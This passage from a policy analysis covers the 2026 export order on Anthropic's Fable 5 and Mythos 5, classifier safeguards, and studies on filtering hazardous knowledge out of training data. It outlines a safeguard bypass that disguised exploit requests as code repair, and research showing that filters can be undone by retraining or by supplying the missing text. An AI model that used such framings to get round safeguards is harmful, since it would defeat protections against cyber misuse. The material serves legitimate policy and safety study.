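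The form of model weights supports that argument. Nobody can read weights as prose, and a computer needs only standard software to run them. People can use downloaded weights without understanding how the model works, just as someone with a 3D printer can make the Liberator without understanding it. Copies are exact and cannot be recalled, which was the Fifth Circuit's concern about new gun files. On Krause's list, the technical nature of weights counts against coverage, as does the fact that their immediate recipient is a machine.

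A language model's output is a reason to treat its weights as protected speech. A gun file makes one object, whereas a language model answers questions on almost any subject, mostly in ordinary prose. A person who asks how a virus spreads has to read the answer, judge it and decide what to do. Researchers also publish weights so that colleagues can examine and modify them, which resembles the exchange between programmers that the Sixth Circuit protected in *Junger*. Under Krause's test, a developer challenging a restriction would need to describe these uses in detail, and Defense Distributed lost because it did not do so for its gun files.

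However, the First Amendment does not always cover text that a person reads. In 2000 the Second Circuit denied coverage to trading software that gave customers buy and sell signals, because its seller meant them to follow the signals without thinking. Blackman and Flores quote the court's phrase for this, "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". A model that coaches a novice through a laboratory procedure one step at a time may come close to that, especially if the novice cannot judge the advice. A model that acts as an agent, writing an attack program and running it on someone else's computer, goes further because nobody has to read anything.

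The comparison therefore depends on how people use the model. A specialised model that turns a short request into a machine-ready design is close to a gun file. A general chatbot without access to other tools is closer to a reference book, though it can answer follow-up questions. Many current models can do both with the same weights. A control on the weights would therefore restrict explanations as well as machine-ready designs, which paragraph (c) is drafted to avoid for guns.

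Capable models also weaken the reason for treating a description differently from a file. Paragraph (c) can leave books uncontrolled because turning a book into a working file takes skill and time. If a model can read the description and write the file, the uncontrolled description is nearly as useful as the controlled file. The government could respond by restricting descriptions too, which would burden far more speech, or by restricting the models that do the conversion. Restricting models would require officials to decide how capable a model must be before the restriction applies.

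Identifying model weights that should be restricted would be harder than identifying a gun file. An engineer can open a file for a receiver and recognise from its shape what it will make, but nobody can tell what a model can do by looking at its weights. Officials would have to test the model, and someone who retrains an open-weight model may later bring out abilities that the tests missed.

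## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The first US rule on model weights was based on how much computing went into training a model, which avoided the problem of testing what the model can do. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the EAR, issued this AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it dealt with advanced chips, but it also added a category for model weights, 4E091, to the Commerce list. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) summarised the category as closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and a computer doing a billion billion per second would need about three years to reach the threshold.

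"Closed-weight" means the developer keeps the weights to itself. Weights that anyone could download stayed uncontrolled, as published information usually does under the EAR. It seems, then, that a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have posted them publicly without one. The threshold was also only a rough guide to danger, because a smaller model trained for one harmful task could fall below it.

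Nobody enforced the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally repealed it on 19 November 2026, in a rule on chips and data centres titled *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the repeal deleted 4E091, and the surviving provisions it lists concern chips. The Commerce list therefore no longer has a category for model weights.

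The category still formally existed in June 2026, but Commerce did not use it against Anthropic. It would have helped little, because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights; they send questions to the company's servers and get answers back.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts.

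A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly created no licence requirement. Anthropic had let officials test Fable 5 in advance. The officials had approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

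At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. This is a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed one before giving Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees, but not permanent residents. It had about 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026).

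Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The shutdown also stopped defensive work. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access during an evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

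The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the order. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

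### The dispute over the bypass

The technique was to present the request as ordinary code repair. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws. It mentioned the exploit code in its account of 30 June.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

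*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass that made a cyber weapon usable. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort when it refused. In his letter, Lutnick instead emphasised the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

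Anthropic's tests show that the results in Amazon's report were available elsewhere, but not what else the same technique might have obtained from a more capable model. Anthropic says the technique exposed only routine defensive work, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government has published no evidence that the technique exposed anything more serious. Anthropic also reports that researchers at Commerce's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another part had treated as inadequate.

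To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks ordinary users' harmless requests more often during everyday programming.

The order only loosely matched the danger. A bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy, and the American could have kept using it if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality.

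Some critics suspected that the order was politically motivated. The government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities. But later that month officials reportedly pressed OpenAI too, asking it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved organisations.

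### Whether a model, or access to it, is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the EAR, authorises Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for an item because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

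Commerce had sent is-informed letters fairly often, but for narrower purposes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes earlier letters that required licences for selling semiconductors and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China. The Anthropic letter applied to all foreigners. Mayer Brown thinks that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing diversion, but finds no precedent for using that fear to justify such a broad licence requirement. The government's best answer is that Anthropic could not have enforced a ban limited to Russian and Chinese intelligence officers, because it did not know who its users were and those officers were unlikely to identify themselves.

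The first provision raised a question of procedure. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, which, on their reading, section 4817 requires before the department identifies a technology for control. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

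Even if Commerce followed the right procedure, the order could apply only to something that counts as technology and that Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that such an order might control.

| What the order might control | Whom it would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can reach them | Customers never receive them |
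| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who get help with, say, an attack program | Lutnick's letter names whole models, not kinds of answer |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Commerce had long held that remote use is not an export |

The weights are the easiest thing to treat as technology, because a foreign government that wanted its own copy of the model would steal them. Yet the EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not name one. The Diffusion Rule had avoided this problem by listing weights directly. A control on the weights would also have affected the wrong people, shutting out some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards but not ordinary foreign users. The deemed export rule, which covers releases to foreigners inside the United States, fits those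 employees reasonably well, but the letter of 26 June exempted them.

A model's answer explaining how to build an attack program might count as technology if someone needed it to produce or use controlled hacking software. Anthropic plainly releases an answer to the person who reads it. But Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves, and most of what they produce has nothing to do with hacking. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that answers nobody has yet requested give only potential access to technology, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

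BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that foreigners who use software or computing power remotely are buying a service. Under these opinions, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an American company could let foreigners use a program on its server if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Using Fable 5 seems to meet those conditions, except perhaps when an answer contains controlled technology. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, but Lutnick's letter appears to assume a different rule.

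Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo. (An API lets a customer's own software use the model.) If the letter did not restrict that access, Anthropic had no legal duty to switch off its service. But Anthropic could hardly have tested that reading in 90 minutes, and it risked criminal penalties if the reading was wrong.

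Supporters of the order could appeal to the purpose of export law. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) argues that controls have always reached intangible technology and software, and that an advanced AI model is the kind of capability they exist to govern. That is a good reason for Congress to give Commerce the power, but it does not show that the existing rules treat a conversation as an export.

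A more technical defence relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities this way, access begins to look like a transfer of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a compiled program to something like its source code, but the EAR do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled program as a deemed export. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the danger is real. Anthropic itself has complained that companies such as DeepSeek extracted abilities from its models. But because distillation takes so many questions, a limit on heavy users would address it much more precisely than a ban on all foreigners.

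The same essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exception for published software. This argument seems weaker because, although many people could use Fable 5, the company had not published the model itself.

In January 2026, the House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked this power. The bill is limited evidence of that, since only one chamber had passed it and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

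BIS's new rule in November did not settle the matter either. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule still controls the export of chips, and their remote use only triggers the licence requirement. It is aimed at rented computing power rather than at people who ask a model questions. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without entirely reversing it.

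The order would also have raised First Amendment questions if it had lasted. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections either way. The June letter offered no published standard for granting a licence and no deadline for deciding on applications, and Mark and Scher expect courts to want both.

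### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The San Jose, California, company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its product on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so they would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to separate foreign users from Americans.

Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm from the order "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary ruling to block enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. It also invoked a provision of the sanctions statute that protects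 "informational materials", such as books and films. That argument had a weakness, because Lutnick had relied on export law, which has no such provision.

Legion's main argument was stronger, but it also faced an obstacle. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for judicial review of government agencies. To win, Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had acted entirely outside its powers, which is harder than showing that it had reasoned badly.

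No court ruled on the order. The government withdrew it a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once it had access again, as its lawyers recount in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The Damnjanovics' free-speech claim over their secrecy order ended similarly, except that a judge dismissed it. An agency may never have to defend a restriction in court if it can impose it overnight and lift it before a hearing.

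### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an example of restricting a model's capabilities without removing any of its knowledge. Both products use the same weights, which can find and exploit software flaws, but they differ in their output safeguards.

When a Fable 5 user asks for something that looks like hacking, a classifier stops the request, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Many requests are ambiguous because attackers and a company's own security staff both look for weaknesses in its systems. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block these requests, along with a further band of probably harmless ones that it calls a safety margin. Someone who tricks the classifier slightly may get an answer to a request within the margin, but would have to trick it further to get anything dangerous. Fable 5 had the widest margin of any Anthropic model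 up to then, and many users complained about it.

Anthropic says Amazon's finding falls within this margin. It distinguishes such minor bypasses from narrow ones, which unlock one harmful task, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful tasks. Nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5 by 30 June, but the company expected someone eventually would. It kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and investigate misuse.

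No one expects output safeguards to be perfect, so a government has to decide how serious a bypass must be before it intervenes. In June it had no agreed measure. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which scores a bypass on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already widely available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
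- how much work it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique

The first point resembles the export rules' exception for published information, because both depend on what a restriction still protects when other sources exist. If Anthropic's tests were sound, Amazon's finding would score low on this point. But the baseline shifts each time a company releases a more capable model. Its competitors can then say that the same help is already available, and the permitted level rises without anyone deciding that it should.

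Lutnick's letter of 26 June worked much like a licence to share technical data with named recipients. It identified the organisations, covered their foreign staff, and left him free to change his decision. But someone licensed to receive a radar drawing can copy it and keep the copies after the licence is revoked. A Mythos 5 customer receives only answers, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls or that cloud companies run for it. Anthropic can keep records of what the customer asks and end access at once, as it did on 12 June, though it cannot take back answers already given.

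Officials know less about what they are approving when they license a model than when they license a technical drawing. A specialist can read the drawing first, but nobody can list what a model will output over a year of a customer's questions. Approval therefore depends mostly on trust in the customer, which probably explains why the government let Mythos 5 return first, although it was the less protected model. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone and the dispute was about its safeguards.

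A list of approved organisations also favours those that officials already know. The first approved for Mythos 5 operate and defend critical infrastructure. A small company that wants to check its own software has to use Fable 5, whose classifiers may block the work. Type III secrecy orders similarly disadvantage inventors without security agreements.

None of this is possible with an open-weight model. A person running a downloaded copy can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals, and the developer has no account to close and no record of what anyone asks. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls then have to work at other points in the chain. To publish a model without a dangerous ability, a developer has to keep the knowledge out of the weights or remove it.

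### Tiered access in late 2026

Anthropic still uses the two product names, and in November 2026 it introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 together. The division between them is the company's own policy and no export licence requires it, since Lutnick has withdrawn the requirements in his letters and BIS has deleted the weights category. The government does influence the policy, and on the day the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on which other American and foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

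The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests. These commitments are voluntary, as is the pre-release review in the June executive order. HSF Kramer doubts that "voluntary" means much when a developer that declines may face an export order at short notice. The firm also reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. That information might let the company comply with another such order without switching the model off for Americans.

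In Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Legion's lawyers called the settlement a truce. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process. Commerce could also act without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce publish the technical features that concern it in a temporary category on its control list, so that every developer would know in advance which models need a licence. The main changes BIS announced in November include no such category for models.

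## Filtering dangerous material out of training data

Data filtering is the most direct way to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model. Several large developers say they filter their data, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. The study, from the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, describes its own biology filter in enough detail to follow.

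### From a topic to a trained model

Suppose a developer wants a new model to know as little as possible about biological weapons.

1. The developer defines what to exclude. This is difficult because a paper on how a virus spreads can help both a vaccine designer and an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from 24,453 documents that other researchers had collected for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons.
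2. A program searches every training document for keywords. In this study, a language model drew up the list from the WMDP documents. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of the keywords to need a closer look.
3. A classifier checks the doubtful documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small language model for this on about 198,000 labelled examples. It should be able to tell a hospital leaflet that mentions pathogens from a paper on modifying them.
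4. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous documents but also discards more harmless ones.
5. The developer trains the model from scratch on what is left.

The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model. A developer that already has a model would also have to train a replacement on the filtered data, which takes much more computing.

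Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the training data contains 500 billion tokens, of which 0.02%, or 100 million, are hazardous and the other 499.9 billion are harmless. Suppose also that the filter catches 95% of the hazardous tokens and wrongly removes 1% of the harmless ones.

- Hazardous tokens that remain: 100 million × 0.05 = 5 million
- Harmless tokens discarded: 499.9 billion × 0.01 = about 5 billion

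The filter discards more than 50 harmless tokens for every hazardous one, but the developer loses only about 1% of the data. The 5 million hazardous tokens that remain would fill about 40 books.

How much a model could learn from the documents a filter misses depends on how often the original data repeated each fact. If the filter misses one document in 20 at random, a fact that appeared in three documents has an 86% chance of disappearing completely. A fact that appeared in 100 documents will probably survive in about five. Filtering therefore works best on semi-public knowledge, which few sources contain. But real filters do not miss at random. A classifier trained mostly on English scientific papers might miss nearly everything on the same subject in another language.

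### What filtering removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens. For most of the training data, they removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the total, without using the classifier. They used the classifier in only one version of the filter, for a final phase of training on more specialised text, where it roughly halved the number of documents removed.

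O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix their test, because a model could score 46% on the original WMDP biology questions just by choosing the longest answer. They dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model could not compare the answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no loss in general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

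Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless subjects, including ordinary chemistry and biology, did not fall significantly. Even the unfiltered model did only slightly better than guessing on the dangerous questions, so the study provides little evidence of how well the same filter would work on a much more capable model.

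Chen and colleagues also found that an accurate classifier can filter training data poorly. They compared six ways of identifying dangerous documents, using artificial examples that a language model had written. The most accurate method required too much computation to run on all the training data, so they tried it as a second check on documents flagged by a classifier that required less. The resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

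Removing whole documents can also miss short passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. They removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not get noticeably worse at biology.

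The effect grew with model size, because unfiltered models improved at medicine much faster than filtered ones as they got bigger. That is encouraging for developers of large models, although the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion weights. Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. The models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones did.

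### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone with an open-weight model can try to teach it what the developer left out. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted this through 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the best post-training methods could withstand. Retraining on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid the post-training methods.

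Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the retraining data to be the harder part, since the makers of WMDP spent over $200,000 on their documents and tests. Much of that work is selecting the relevant material, and Judge Warren thought this kind of selection made Morland's hydrogen-bomb article dangerous. A filter also does some of the selection, because it gathers the suspicious documents in one place. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the material their filter removed.

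Giving the model the missing information in the prompt is much easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers. When they included the relevant summary with each question, the filtered models answered well. Another safeguard, applied after training to disrupt the model's processing of dangerous topics, blocked many of these answers. No combination of safeguards held up when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of AI safety research, names online search as a limit on what filtering can guarantee.

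O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model. This is true of a single fact, but a novice may still need help choosing among sources and understanding them. Their test gave the model the right summary, so it did not measure how well the model chooses sources. A model that was never trained on a subject might be worse at recognising which papers matter.

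A developer that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by training one filtered model and connecting it to a database of sensitive papers only when a trusted customer is using it. The result would resemble Anthropic's division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, except that an ordinary user who got past the safeguards could extract less knowledge from the model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information about the excluded topics to the training data. This did not help, and the filtered models often scored higher on the dangerous questions afterwards. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

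### Viruses and genome models

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. A genome model predicts DNA much as a language model predicts words, and scientists use such models to design proteins or estimate what a mutation will do. Developers usually release them as open-weight models, and filtering has been their preferred safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained on data that excluded a large set of viral proteins.

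Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well Evo 2's exclusion held. After less than an hour of retraining on one processor, the model could predict the sequences of a virus species it had not been trained on, provided it had been trained on close relatives. It did much worse with more distant relatives, even after far more retraining. After about 29 hours of retraining, the correlation between its rankings of mutation effects in human viruses and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164. A perfect ranking would score 1, so this was still weak, but it approached the score of a model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Wei and colleagues also found some of the relevant information in Evo 2's internal activity without any retraining.

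Nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it was hard to tell how much capability the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues addressed this by training protein models with and without viral proteins, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. As the unfiltered models grew, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while the filtered models improved only 36% as much. For other proteins, the two groups improved almost equally.

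Most of the average loss in performance came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while some other families showed almost none. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance in models of every size, and took only about $80 of computing even for the largest.

These results measure how well a model predicts sequences and mutations, which is far from making a virus. But they suggest why filtering was easier to undo here than in *Deep Ignorance*. Viral sequences are already in large public databases, sorted by species, so nobody has to spend $200,000 assembling them.

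### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose hacking ability it had tried to limit. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had seen its model get steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this extra training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks the model practised. It removed both before the open release but kept ordinary programming tasks.

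Moonshot's test gives the model a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with the source code and a short hint, and asks it to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
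| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training raised the score by 57 points without the cuts and 48 points with them, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the gain, and the released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

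Moonshot says it does not want its open models to advance what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By this standard, the released score of 81% is acceptable as long as closed models do better. The permitted level therefore rises as closed models improve, as it does under Anthropic's proposed scale for bypasses. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as people checking old software that nobody else reviews.

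### Why facts may be easier to withhold than skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. They contrast such knowledge with general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Filtering out toxic text has had much less durable effects.

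Hacking seems to fall between the two. It requires some precise facts, such as how a particular operating system manages memory, but much of the work is reading code, finding flaws and writing programs that exploit them. A programmer who fixes bugs does nearly the same things. If a developer removes every document about cyberattacks but leaves millions of examples of debugging, the model can still learn most of the skill.

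A model can also improve at programming through trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success, it can write an attack, run it and try again if it fails. It has fewer chances to learn biology this way. It cannot work out from general principles how a certain mutation will affect a virus in ferrets, because someone has to do the experiment. If only a few papers report the result, removing them leaves a gap that the model may not be able to fill by reasoning.

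The available experiments do not compare biology and hacking fairly, though. Moonshot filtered only the later training of a model that could already solve a third of the tasks, while the biology studies trained models from scratch. Kimi K3 also has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot tested whether its model could carry out an attack, whereas the biology studies mostly asked multiple-choice questions about facts. Diagnosing a failed laboratory procedure is a skill too, and a model might learn much of it from harmless experiments. A fair test would train two large models from scratch, one without hazardous biology material and one without hacking material, and give both practical tasks.

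### Knowledge that no document contained

A model's ability to reason limits what filtering can do, and a better classifier can't remove that limit. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages so that the recipient can check who sent them. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as an experimental system meant to withstand future quantum computers. Its designers came from Leiden and several other institutions, and it was a candidate for an American standard.

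HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The attack uses a symmetry of this lattice that nobody had exploited before, according to The Hacker News (2026). It recovers the secret key of HAWK's smallest version in about three hours and 42 minutes on a powerful server. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the finding does not affect any system in use.

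No filter could have removed this attack from the training data, because nobody had written it down. Filtering on the keyword "HAWK" would have removed the designers' own papers, which anyone checking the scheme needs. The model combined public mathematics, much as G. I. Taylor calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph.

But Claude Mythos Preview had presumably learned from decades of papers on breaking codes, and a researcher was working with it, so the HAWK result doesn't show that a model trained without those papers could have found the attack. A developer might prevent such discoveries by removing all research on code-breaking, or even the mathematics of lattices. The model would then also be unable to find weaknesses before a standard is adopted, which is when the HAWK attack was found.

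The risk that a model will rediscover filtered material is greatest in mathematics and software, where it can check its own answers, and smaller where an answer depends on measurements that only a few laboratories have made. Cryptographers outside the government took only a few years to rediscover what GCHQ had kept secret, and a capable model may take much less time.

### A filter compared with a secrecy order

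A secrecy order and a training-data filter both act before knowledge reaches the people or the model they are meant to keep it from, but they differ in most other ways.

| | Secrecy order | Data filter |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The inventor and others who know of the order | One developer |
| What it covers | One invention | Every document that matches a topic |
| What happens to the source | The government keeps the application unpublished | The documents stay public |
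| How to correct a mistake | The agency lifts the order | The developer trains the model further |

Because the documents stay public, a filter should harm research less than the wartime and later secrecy orders, which measurably reduced follow-on invention. A virologist can still read the papers that the developer removed from the training data and loses only the model's help with them. That loss will matter more as scientists come to rely on models to search the literature.

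The public source is also the filter's main weakness, because another developer can train on the same documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model from November 2026, lists personal data and sexually explicit or similar content among the material its developers filtered out. It leaves targeted detection of individual harms to future work. In Moonshot's own comparison, DeepSeek's model scored almost five points higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on a test of hacking skills, so someone who finds Kimi's skills too limited can download DeepSeek's model instead.

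A filter can still delay the spread of dangerous knowledge if the filtered model is well ahead of the others. When a developer releases the most capable open-weight biology model without that knowledge, the delay lasts until a competitor trains an equally capable model without a filter, and the developer doesn't control how long that takes.

### Controlling biological data at the source

The retraining results give biologists a reason to consider restricting access to the data itself. If a filter fails because anyone can download the missing data for free, restricting access would make every developer's filter harder to undo.

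Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would sort biological data into tiers. Nearly all of it would stay open. Only approved scientists could use the small class of data that could most help a model predict or design dangerous traits. This class would include new measurements of how mutations affect a virus's ability to spread between people. Many databases already restrict human genetic data in a similar way, releasing it only to approved applicants to protect patients' privacy.

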